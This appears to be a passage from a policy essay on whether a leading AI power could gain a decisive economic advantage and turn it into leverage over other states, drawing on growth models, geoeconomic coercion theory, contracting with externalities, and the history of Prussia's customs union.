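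Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. The reports behind such estimates differ widely. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the figure at roughly 4 times for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The 9% has also been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

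Crossing the threshold might not lead to lasting economic dominance. AI research has weak links of its own, which could slow progress again. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving much at other work. The leader would then have far better AI researchers but might not be much richer.

There is less evidence for the reinvestment loop. AI companies buy more chips as their models improve, but most of the money comes from investors who expect future returns, rather than from current revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI does not yet seem to have produced much extra national income to reinvest.

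Meanwhile, followers have kept fairly close. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

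Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a rival that stays the same number of months behind also stays the same number of points behind, but if progress accelerated, the gap in points would grow, as the gap between Davidson's two economies does. We can learn little from these comparisons about a leader that keeps its best model to itself, which is the situation Kokotajlo worries about.

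A lead could also last without growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and also copies a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader moves at a constant speed ν, faster than the follower's own research speed a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. Sytsma's model doesn't produce this steady lead, because the leader's independent advantages fade after the head start and only feedback can keep it in front.

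In Gan's illustrative case, copying removes 10.6% of the gap each month, which on its own would halve the gap in about six and a half months. The fastest copying in Sytsma's range takes 2.3 years to halve it. These figures differ partly because Gan considers AI models while Sytsma considers the technology of a whole economy, which probably spreads more slowly. Gan's figure also comes from a scenario, not measurements. But if copying is even half as fast as Gan supposes, many more of Sytsma's gaps would close.

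Copying gets slower as the follower runs out of things to copy. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma tested whether a follower could still change the outcome after falling far behind. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and went back to the point where the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. He then changed the parameters to imitate two kinds of policy.

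Full-stack denial keeps advanced chips from the leader and makes it harder to turn income into new hardware. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and procurement rules in other countries to limit where the leader's AI can spread. Strong denial averted the hundredfold gap in 11.5% of runs with self-improving AI and 92.8% of runs without it. Strong containment averted it in 0.8% and 19.3%, respectively. When strong denial failed to avert the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without it. Sytsma likewise concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that export controls and similar tools can gain time but may not contain AI permanently.

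These percentages depend on how strong he made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which is too little to make it negative in most runs with self-improving AI. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research would look much more effective. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early and far fewer if it begins later. It fits the other runs less well, because weak denial at a fivefold gap works in 30.1% of cases and strong denial in 92.8%, and strong denial is only slightly less effective if it begins somewhat later.

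It is less clear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person could carry out full-stack denial. The follower or its allies would have to control something the leader needs, such as the machines that make advanced chips. In the simulations, the policy costs the follower nothing and the leader doesn't retaliate.

The results also don't quite match Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage as one that the follower cannot feasibly undo. He counts as decisive every simulation run in which the gap is widening without intervention. These include runs in which the leader ends up only slightly richer, and others in which a strong policy would have prevented a hundredfold gap.

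### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people at every task. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. But while people remain important to production, extra AI adds less to income, and the feedback through deployment is weaker. These effects disappear as AI takes over most of the work. He also assumes that AI does what its operators want, so no bloc loses control of its systems or has to slow down to make them safe.

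Sytsma's model fixes the two blocs, so followers cannot form an alliance and members of the leading bloc cannot leave it. The model also omits trade in goods and services. Davidson's argument about trading blocs depends on both trade and countries' ability to change alliances. Alliances would probably help followers. Trade could help them by spreading technology, or hurt them by giving them less reason to develop their own.

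Even if a leader's income per person were a hundred times everyone else's, its share of world output would still depend on its population. The United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, would produce about 81% of world output. An equally rich leader with a much smaller population could produce less than half.

A decisive economic advantage gives the leader far more resources, but Sytsma warns that this is not the same as coercive dominance. The leader might not want to control other states, and they might not have to obey. He leaves open whether such wealth would become political or military power, which he thinks depends on institutions, deterrence and governments' choices.

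## How does economic size turn into leverage over other states?

Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists have studied how a rich country can get others to do what it wants. They usually start from dependence, arguing that a country has leverage over a trading partner if ending their trade would hurt the partner more.

The economist Albert Hirschman developed the idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His immediate concern was how Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours before the Second World War. Suppose two countries sell each other goods worth 10 a year, and one produces 1,000 while the other produces 50. Those sales equal 1% of the larger country's output and 20% of the smaller one's. If the trade stops, the smaller country has to find new customers and suppliers for a fifth of its economy, so it will give up more to keep the trade going.

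A large economy usually has this advantage over its smaller partners, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. A small country can have leverage over a much larger one if it sells something the larger one can't replace, and a large country that doesn't trade has no trade to cut off. In one of Davidson's scenarios, the leader gives up trade in order to outgrow the rest of the world. It would also give up this kind of leverage, though it could still offer its technology to countries that accepted its terms.

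Adam Smith thought free trade would protect countries from this kind of leverage, because commerce would run through so many small channels that losing one would hardly matter. Hirschman doubted this, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. He thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power, and he invented an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. He also wanted governments to hand some of their economic sovereignty to an international institution.

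Hirschman mostly considered trade between pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at whole networks in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. In many networks, most traffic passes through a few central nodes, and a state with legal authority over a node can exploit it in two ways. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises these as denying adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and gathering information from the traffic (the panopticon effect).

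SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has given governments a way both to monitor others and to cut them off. The United States obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A company that supplied AI to foreign ministries might likewise be able to end the service or read what officials asked the AI. Reading their questions would require no threat, and the officials might never find out.

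### When a target gives in

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have turned these ideas into a formal theory. Its central condition is that a target complies if

V − T ≥ V°

A target will accept a leader's demand if complying costs it no more than losing access to the leader's goods or services would. A bank that earns 100 with access and 70 without it will accept any demand that costs it up to 30, so the leader's power over the bank is 30. The leader can ask the bank for money or ask it to stop lending to a rival. It can also ask a government for a tariff or a political concession.

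The leader can lower V° by threatening not to sell, which works best when the target has no good substitute. Threatening not to buy works best when the target has few other customers. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas have been less effective because China and India still buy them. Whether a threat to withdraw financial support works depends on whether anyone else will provide it. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while it was under attack in the currency markets, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal.

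A leader can also combine several threats. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), buyers receive goods before they pay, so they can cheat suppliers by not paying. Suppose a buyer's future business is worth 100 if it keeps two suppliers and 80 if it keeps only one. Cheating one supplier then costs it 20, so each supplier can safely let it owe up to 20. If the leader gets both suppliers to cut off any buyer who cheats either of them, cheating costs the buyer 100. The two suppliers can then safely let it owe 100 in total, up from 40. The extra trade makes the buyer better off, and the leader can demand part of the gain.

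Clayton and colleagues use this to explain China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans to developing countries with trade. A government that defaults also risks losing the trade, so it can borrow more than it otherwise could, and China can ask for political concessions in return. The leader's power here comes from a higher V, and the borrower may be better off than without the leader.

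Something similar can happen with public goods, which benefit many countries whether or not they help to pay. According to *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), a very large country may gain enough from such goods to lead the effort to provide them. The political scientist Stephen Krasner pointed out that such a country can make everyone better off while choosing the arrangement it prefers.

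The theory assumes that each target is a tiny firm. The leader can credibly threaten to cut off such a firm because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. This assumption fits pressure on individual firms better than a confrontation between major powers.

Sometimes the leader does better by threatening a government than by threatening companies directly. Suppose losing the leader's technology would cost a country's exporters 50 and its telephone companies 5. The leader wants the telephone companies to give up a rival's equipment, which would cost them 20. If the leader threatened only the telephone companies, they would refuse, because they would lose less by being cut off. But their government would order them to comply, because the country would lose 55 by refusing and 20 by complying. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes this as pooling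 the leader's power over different parts of the economy.

Threatening firms has a different advantage. When one firm drops a rival's technology, the technology becomes slightly less useful to the others because fewer firms share it. No firm takes this into account when it gives in, but a government would. Clayton and colleagues find that a leader prefers to target firms when this effect is strong, and to target governments when it cares more about getting rid of the rival's technology. They assume that a government does nothing to protect its firms in advance, so they probably overstate how easy it is to pressure firms.

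### Why leverage rises steeply near full dependence

How much a target loses depends on what it can still buy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one supplier's product can easily replace another's. A standard formula gives the price of a bundle of inputs from several suppliers:

P = (Σ aᵢ·pᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

Here pᵢ is each supplier's price and aᵢ reflects how useful its product is. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If a leader with share s cuts the buyer off, the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its former size, and the same money buys only (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)) times as much as before. The table shows the resulting loss for three values of σ. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the first value for financial services and the last for all other goods and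 services.

| Leader's share of the bundle | Loss if σ = 1.78 (finance) | Loss if σ = 3 | Loss if σ = 6 (everything else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 59% | 29% | 13% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 90% | 60% |

The loss grows steeply because it depends on the share left to other suppliers. When the leader's share rises from 90% to 99%, that remainder falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%. A buyer cut off from the leader has to spend its whole budget on products it previously chose to use very little. As σ approaches 1, every supplier becomes indispensable, and even a leader with a small share can do enormous damage.

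This also means that two suppliers acting separately have less power than one that controls both shares. With σ at 3, a supplier with 45% of the bundle can impose a loss of 26%, while two such suppliers acting together could impose a loss of 68%. A follower that can buy from both the United States and China is therefore much safer than the size of either suggests, as long as the two countries don't cooperate against it.

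The loss to the whole economy is usually much smaller than the loss in one bundle. If the bundle takes 5% of spending and the economy keeps dividing its spending in the same proportions, a 68% loss in the bundle reduces what the economy can buy by only about 5.6%.

Clayton and colleagues apply a fuller version of the formula that includes domestic substitutes to trade data for 2019. They find that finance is a major source of American power, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of a country's foreign financial services. If a bloc supplying 90% cut a country off, the cost of its foreign financial services would rise about 19-fold, compared with about eightfold if the bloc supplied 80%. A rival provider with a tenth of the market can thus protect a small or medium-sized country from much of the pressure without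 gaining much power over it. The elasticities are hard to estimate, so the difference between finance and manufacturing is more reliable than these multiples.

A leader that understands this has a reason to sell cheaply before it threatens anyone. Low prices discourage other countries from building alternatives on a useful scale. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China could rationally subsidise its manufacturing exports for this purpose, even though economists usually advise a large exporter to push its prices up. An AI leader could sell access to its models below cost until its foreign competitors went out of business.

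### What AGI might change

AGI could make followers much more dependent on the leader. If they rented AI for most of their engineering, legal and administrative work, the bundle might take half of their spending rather than 5%. Losing a leader that supplied 90% of the bundle would then cost the economy 44% instead of 5.6%, again with σ at 3. The formula assumes that firms have had time to adjust, so the loss would be larger in the first months, especially if the people who used to do the work had forgotten how.

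The leader might meanwhile need less from abroad. Its AI systems could design replacements for imported machines, and its robots could make goods it now buys abroad. If its domestic economy were large enough, losing foreign customers would also matter less.

But a follower could rely on AI for almost everything and still have little to fear if it could switch to another supplier. The leader's leverage comes from its share of the AI that the follower could use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, no provider had a fifth of the usage in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and an intelligence explosion could quickly make the second-best model a poor substitute. For now, though, a country that lost access to one company's models could turn to others.

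The supply chain behind the models is far more concentrated, and the leader depends on it too. These are some of Akimitsu's figures:

| Input | Largest supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% |
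| Silicon metal | China | 87% |
| Gallium | China | 99% |

An American leader would need all of these or replacements for them. China would need ASML's machines and Taiwan's factories, or equivalents of its own. Akimitsu also finds that a threat to withhold a mineral is much more dangerous than a threat to charge more for it. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add only 0.9%, but without gallium the manufacturer couldn't make the chip at all. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

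This leverage might not last, because China's dominance comes more from its refineries than from its mineral deposits. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, deposits are more widely spread than refining. Gallium has no ore of its own and comes from aluminium ores, so other countries could recover it if they built the plants. A leader with millions of AI engineers might design those plants quickly, but it would still have to build and power them. New power stations in the United States typically wait about five years for a grid connection.

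Suppliers would therefore have the most leverage early on, and those that waited too long to use it might find that the leader had replaced what they sell. The leader's own leverage would be greatest later, once followers have reorganised their economies around its AI.

### The limits of economic coercion

Countries that expect threats can prepare for them. Suppose a country's banks would be worth 100 using the leader's payment system. They would be worth 60 using a home-built system if they all adopted it, but only 40 if that system had been neglected for years. Once the banks depend on the leader's system, the leader can demand 60 by threatening to cut them off, leaving them with 40. The government does better to ban the leader's system from the start and keep the 60.

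In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, every country reasons this way, and the leader loses all its power. The world also loses the benefits of a common system, because each government ignores how its ban affects everyone else. Each country that leaves makes the leader's system less useful, giving the next more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on assuming the leader will take everything it can. In their more general model, countries still move away from the leader, but not necessarily altogether. They can gain much of the protection by diversifying a few critical inputs, because leverage falls steeply once a modest alternative exists.

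Sanctions have also failed more often than they have worked. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined about 200 episodes since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sanctioning country wanted a modest change of policy, and roughly 30% of the time or less when it wanted something bigger. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), had already disputed an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the 40, and argued that military force had settled 18 of the other 35.

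Hufbauer and colleagues disagreed with Pape largely over what counts as success. They gave sanctions credit for contributing to a partly successful result, even when other pressure also played a part. Pape counted a success only when the target conceded a significant part of what the other side demanded and nothing else explained the concession better. Records of sanctions also tend to miss the threats that worked best, because a target that gives in at once is never sanctioned.

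We can't learn much from either count about a leader that supplies 90% of something a country can't do without, because few past sanctions involved anything close to that level of dependence. But joining a system that a country can never leave is a very large concession, and sanctions have a poor record of winning large ones. Clayton and colleagues say that researchers still need credible evidence on what economic threats cause, as opposed to what happens after them.

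A leader can keep more partners by limiting its own demands. In the payments example, if it could bind itself to take no more than 20, the banks would keep 80 by joining and their government would have no reason to ban the system, so the leader would get 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues use this logic to explain why a dominant country might support international rules that restrain only itself. They suggest that weaker American and Chinese commitment to such rules may have contributed to the recent rise in economic threats, and that many countries are now reconsidering how much to depend on either country.

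The promise works only if others expect the leader to keep it. An AI leader may find it especially hard to convince its partners, who know that in a few years it will be stronger and they will have fewer alternatives. A government that accepts the offer of 80 today has to consider what the leader will demand once the home-built system is gone.

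## Why would a country join a system it never wanted?

A leader with what Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power doesn't need to threaten anyone. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argues that when some states launch a new arrangement and the old one collapses, the others may join because being left out is worse than joining, even if they wish the new arrangement had never been started.

Many scholars of international institutions had held that all members gain from them. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a well-known example, argues that states build institutions to make it easier to strike bargains and check that others keep them. On this view, a country that signs expects to be better off than it was before. For Gruber, its signature shows only that it expects to be better off than if it stayed out.

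From 1979, the European Monetary System kept its members' exchange rates within agreed limits. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, Gruber (1999) argues that Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred to keep their floating exchange rates, and joined only because France and Germany could have gone ahead without them. He makes the same argument about the North American Free Trade Agreement in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), where he writes that Mexico and Canada "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the agreement, although nobody had bullied them into it.

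Governments' real preferences are hard to establish. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, asked the United States for trade talks in 1990, which doesn't look reluctant. Gruber could answer that Canada already had a deal with the United States by then, so Mexico was trying not to fall behind. The request fits both explanations, and only evidence of what Mexico wanted before Canada's deal could show which is right. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance welcomes Gruber's account of why states join institutions when concern for the balance of power should keep them out, but disagrees with his explanation of why such institutions have multiplied.

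### Two followers and one leader

Suppose two followers, A and B, each get 10 from an arrangement they share. If one of them joins a new system, the other is alone outside it and gets 5. The leader publicly offers A 11 and B 6.

| | B refuses | B joins |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 6 |
| **A joins** | A gets 11, B gets 5 | A gets 11, B gets 6 |

A does better by joining, whatever B does. B can see this, so it expects A to join and joins too, because that gets it 6 rather than 5. Together they now get 17 instead of 20, although the leader has threatened nobody. If the system is worth 18 to the leader, the leader makes a profit of 1, while the three countries together lose 2.

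The leader could try to save money by offering 6 to each. But then both followers would do best if both refused, and they would refuse if they trusted each other. The extra payment to A makes trust irrelevant. Economists call this divide and conquer. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan works out a general version in which the leader ranks the followers and designs the offers to secure their acceptance one at a time, starting with the first.

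An even cheaper offer would pay 11 to a country that joins alone and 6 to each if both join. Each country again does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join and receive 12 between them, and the leader never has to pay the 11.

A binding pact between the followers would defeat all these offers. If neither could join without the other's consent, the leader would have to pay them more than 20 in total, so it would not be worth launching a system that yields 18. The leader could still launch a system worth 30, but the followers would no longer lose by it.

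Without a court to enforce the pact, A can gain 1 by breaking it. If the leader promises the 11 to whoever signs first, B has the same temptation, and each also has to worry about being left outside. B could pay A to stay. If A leaves, B has to accept 6, which is a loss of 4, so it can afford to give A 3. A would then have 13 and B 7, which the leader can't match without losing money. This works only if A believes that B will keep paying.

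Talking to each other helps countries less than a binding pact does. Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier tested a similar game in *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment in which a seller tries to sign up buyers to keep a competitor out of the market. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, letting the buyers talk beforehand made the contracts less effective at excluding the competitor and the terms more generous. When the seller could offer different terms, exclusion became more common, and sellers divided the buyers more often if the buyers could talk. Governments know each other better than strangers in a laboratory do, but they also have more to gain from a separate deal.

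### Contracts that harm outsiders

In *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), the economist Ilya Segal put many examples of this kind into one model, where one party makes offers to several others and what each of them gets depends on what the rest sign. When the offers are public in this model, the party making them keeps the total gain minus what the others could get by refusing. It can therefore profit from an arrangement that shrinks the total, as long as what the others could get by refusing falls by more.

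Segal finds that too many parties sign an agreement when signing harms those who stay out, and too few when it helps them. An AI leader could create both kinds of system. If a safety agreement lowered the risk of a catastrophe everywhere, countries outside it would benefit without accepting any limits, so many might stay out. A technology bloc that took customers and engineers away from outsiders would pressure them to join. A leader that wanted more members for its safety agreement might therefore tie it to the bloc.

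Segal shows that a leader that could make every offer depend on everyone's answers would choose whatever produces the largest total and threaten refusers with the harshest available punishment. In the two-follower example, the old arrangement produces 20 and the new system 18, so the leader would keep the old arrangement and charge each follower almost 5 for it. Economists would call this result efficient, even though the leader, like someone running a protection racket, collects the payments by threat.

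A 1991 article by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley began the literature on "naked exclusion", in which a seller pays customers not to buy from a competitor. Suppose there are three customers. Each would gain 12 if a cheaper competitor entered the market, and the established seller earns 9 from each without competition. The competitor needs at least two customers to cover its costs. The seller can pay two of them slightly more than 12 each to sign exclusive contracts, which costs about 24 and protects earnings of 27. The third customer gets neither a payment nor a cheaper supplier. Training an advanced AI model also has a large fixed cost, so a leader might prevent a foreign competitor from appearing by signing up enough governments early.

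Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, study what happens when refusing becomes less attractive as fewer parties remain free. They rule out failures of coordination, so the followers don't lose merely because each fears what the others will do. The leader still wins by first making good offers to several followers at once, then approaching the rest one by one with offers close to the worst that any of them could get by staying out. Genicot and Ray find that if the leader can return to those who refuse, the followers can sometimes hold it off for a while, but all eventually give in. Even very patient followers end up with less than they would have had if everyone had stayed free.

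### Dominoes

A system can also spread without a leader planning whom to pay. The economist Richard Baldwin proposed a domino theory of trade blocs, which he and Rieder applied to Europe in *A Test of Endogenous Trade Bloc Formation Theory on EU Data*. When a bloc removes tariffs between its members, exporters outside it lose sales to competitors inside, so they press their own governments to join. Each new member enlarges the bloc and increases the sales that outsiders lose, so countries that were content to stay out start asking to join.

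Suppose a country outside the bloc loses 2 for every member the bloc has. Four outsiders would lose 3, 5, 7 and 9 by joining. If the bloc starts with two members, staying out means losing 4, so the country that would lose 3 joins. Staying out then means losing 6, so the next country joins, and so on until all four are in. The last one accepts a loss of 9 to avoid a loss of 10, although it would have lost nothing if the bloc had never existed. If the bloc had started with only one member, staying out would have meant losing 2, and nobody would have joined.

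Baldwin and Jaimovich (2012), in *Are Free Trade Agreements contagious?*, found this kind of contagion in data on trade agreements, and the result held after they controlled for many other economic and political causes. This is good evidence that countries sign agreements partly to defend themselves against other countries' agreements, but weaker evidence for Gruber's argument, because a country could sign defensively and still end up better off than before the first agreement.

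A shared AI system might spread in the same way if companies in member countries got better AI than companies outside. Exporters in countries outside the system would then argue for joining, so the leader would need to do little lobbying itself.

### What makes leaving costly

B accepts 6 inside the system because, when it signs, it could get only 5 outside. A few years later, it might get only 2 outside. The leader could then cut B's share to just above 2 without B leaving, unless something held the leader to the original terms.

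Network effects are part of the reason. The old arrangement was worth 10 to each follower because both were in it, so B can't restore it by leaving alone. Suppose both could leave together and get 7 each after paying to rebuild it. B would gain 1, because it now gets 6, but A would lose 4, because it now gets 11 from the leader. A therefore has no reason to leave with B, so the unequal payments that first divided the followers also keep them in the system.

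Lost skills make leaving harder, and so does infrastructure, because power lines, data centres and identity systems built to the leader's design may not work with anything else.

A country that leaves would also lose access to the leader's AI models if they run in the leader's own data centres. A country with its own copy of an open-weight model could keep using it, but would have to make any improvements itself. Leaving would also take a huge amount of planning, which governments would by then be using AI to do, so they would have to rely on either the leader's AI or something less capable.

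Europe's monetary history shows that a country can leave a shared system more easily when it has a working substitute. Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990 and left in September 1992, when it could no longer hold up the value of the pound. It could leave at once because it still had its own currency and central bank. In July 2015, Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum, but about a week later their government accepted terms at least as harsh, partly because it feared having to leave the euro, which would have meant launching a new currency during a banking crisis.

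### Is this coercion?

Gruber denies that anyone coerced Mexico or Canada. Whether he is right depends on the baseline we compare the leader's proposal with. For B, an offer of 6 is a gain compared with 5 but a loss compared with 10.

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the other person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events. In one of his examples, a man who beats his slave every day promises one morning to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one the target would prefer, so the slave-owner is making a threat.

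This doesn't settle B's case, because B loses the 10 either way and gets 6 if it joins or 5 if it refuses. The leader has harmed B and then made it an offer, which is not quite a threat on Nozick's account. The case would be different if the leader said it would launch the system only if B refused some other demand.

David Zimmerman replied to Nozick in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), arguing that an offer can be coercive too. If a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a bad job there the next day, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because the owner has prevented the man from having something better. The same offer from another employer on the island might be exploitation but would not be coercion. On this view, the leader coerces B if it has prevented B from keeping the old arrangement.

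It is less clear that the leader prevented B from keeping its 10, because it only paid A to leave an arrangement that A was free to leave. The answer depends on whether B had any claim on A's cooperation. Zimmerman wanted to define coercion without first settling who has a right to what, but that question is hard to avoid here. The case for calling this coercion is stronger if the leader's contract forbids A to deal with B, and weaker if A simply prefers the new system.

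B would probably get little help from the law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration.

### When the mechanism fails

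Exclusion is unprofitable if a competitor can manage with few customers. If the competitor in the three-customer example needed only one, the established seller would have to pay all three more than 12 each, or over 36 in total, to protect earnings of 27. In *Naked Exclusion*, a reply to later work on their model, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stress that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile except under limited conditions, one of which is that firms in the industry need a certain scale to operate.

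Training the most advanced AI models meets that condition, but running an existing open-weight model doesn't. A country that can download a good model has an alternative that doesn't depend on whether its neighbours stay free. Bloch and Gomes, in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, find that bargaining leads to efficient results when nobody's outside option depends on what others do, provided the parties coordinate. When outside options depend on others' choices, the results may be inefficient. Open-weight models therefore protect followers from this mechanism as long as they stay close to the leader's best models.

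The first leader also has to offer followers more when there is a second system. If a rival leader would give a lone follower 9, the first leader has to offer B more than 9 and A more than 10, which is more than its system is worth. The followers are safest if they can use this competition without joining either side. If the old arrangement collapses anyway, they may each end up with 9 in a system they didn't want, which is better than 6 or 5.

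The leader also needs its offers to be public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if each party sees only its own offer and an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others. In the two-follower example, B accepts 6 because it knows that A has an offer of 11. If the offers were secret and A expected B to join, the leader could get A to join for 6 as well, so B would have no reason to believe that A had been offered 11. Secrecy doesn't necessarily protect the followers, since both might still accept 6 if each expected the other to join, but the leader could no longer be sure that they would.

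Finally, a leader has go-it-alone power only if it can proceed without the followers that refuse. Suppose the system is worth 18 with both followers in it and nothing with only one. If B refuses, the leader gives up, A goes back to the old arrangement and B keeps its 10. B therefore has no reason to accept 6. A leader that mainly wants wealth can leave some countries out, but one that wants to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI system needs every country that could train one. It could monitor the world's AI chips without Iceland's consent but not without China's, so China could hold out for much better terms.

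## What happened when earlier powers tried this?

In the nineteenth century, Prussia drew most of the German states into its customs union. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, moved nearly all their trading partners into the new World Trade Organization. Some of the states that joined these systems had tried to stay out, and others had earlier refused some of the terms they eventually accepted. Britain's control of the world's telegraph cables and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb looked at least as powerful, but neither country used its advantage to build a system that its rivals had to join.

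### Prussia's customs union

After Napoleon's defeat, Germany consisted of 39 sovereign states, most with their own tariffs. The economist Friedrich List complained in 1819 that a merchant trading between Hamburg and Austria had to cross ten states and pay ten transit duties. Prussia had hoped to annex all of Saxony at the peace congress of 1814–15, but Britain wanted a strong power on the French border, so Prussia got the Rhineland and Westphalia instead. It now held long stretches of both the Rhine and the Elbe, the main routes by which coffee, sugar and other overseas goods reached central and southern Germany. Sending a tonne of freight by river cost less than 2% as much as sending it by country road, so inland states had few ways around Prussia.

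In 1818 Prussia abolished nearly all its internal duties and set a single tariff at its borders. It also taxed goods passing through. Small states entirely inside Prussian territory gave in first, since their imports had to cross Prussian land anyway. By joining, they got a share of the common revenue in proportion to their population.

Hesse-Darmstadt, which had severe money troubles, asked Prussia for a customs agreement in 1825. Prussia refused, but in 1828 it agreed on generous terms, giving the small state an equal say over future changes to the tariff even though its membership brought Prussia hardly any revenue. Prussia wanted to put pressure on neighbouring states, above all Hesse-Cassel, which lay between the two halves of Prussia and earned money from traders who took the long way round. The economic historian Florian Ploeckl argues that Prussia chose the order of its negotiations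 so that each new member made staying out more costly for the rest, which would make the deal with Hesse-Darmstadt a divide-and-conquer offer.

The other states saw the danger, and in September 1828 Hanover, Saxony, Hesse-Cassel and several more promised one another not to sign separate customs agreements. In 1830 angry citizens wrecked customs offices in Hesse-Cassel. The next year, after Belgium's revolt had weakened Dutch control of the Rhine's outlet to the sea, the states along the river agreed to lower barriers to river trade. Traders abandoned the roads through Hesse-Cassel, its transit revenue collapsed, and in August 1831 it broke its promise and joined Prussia's customs system. Austria and Britain tried and failed to stop this through the German Confederation's courts.

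Bavaria and Württemberg had formed a southern customs union, but they were far from the sea. King Ludwig I of Bavaria came to support a deal with Prussia because he feared that the cost of the existing tariffs would lead to a revolution. On 1 January 1834 the two unions, together with Saxony and the Thuringian states, became the Zollverein (customs union), with about 23.5 million people. Baden joined in 1835 and Hanover signed in 1851, while the ports of Hamburg and Bremen stayed out until 1888. States with their own coast could wait because they could reach the world market without going through Prussia.

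Keller and Shiue (2014), in *Endogenous Formation of Free Trade Agreements*, compared wheat prices in 40 cities and found that the Zollverein reduced the price gaps between them by about a third. A simple comparison of members and non-members gives a much smaller figure, because the states that joined early differed from those that joined late. Keller and Shiue think states joined mainly for access to markets, and they point out that Prussia could not make a sovereign ruler join against his will. Railways probably did more than customs treaties to bring prices together, perhaps three times as much.

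Prussia's geography may have been essential to the customs union. Simulations of each state's potential tariff revenue suggest that if Prussia had received Saxony instead of the Rhineland, it would have collected more on its own and had no reason to build the union. The simulations assume that governments cared mainly about revenue. That is plausible for states so deep in debt, but Prussia also wanted to join its two halves, and its finance minister was willing to lose revenue for a while to do it.

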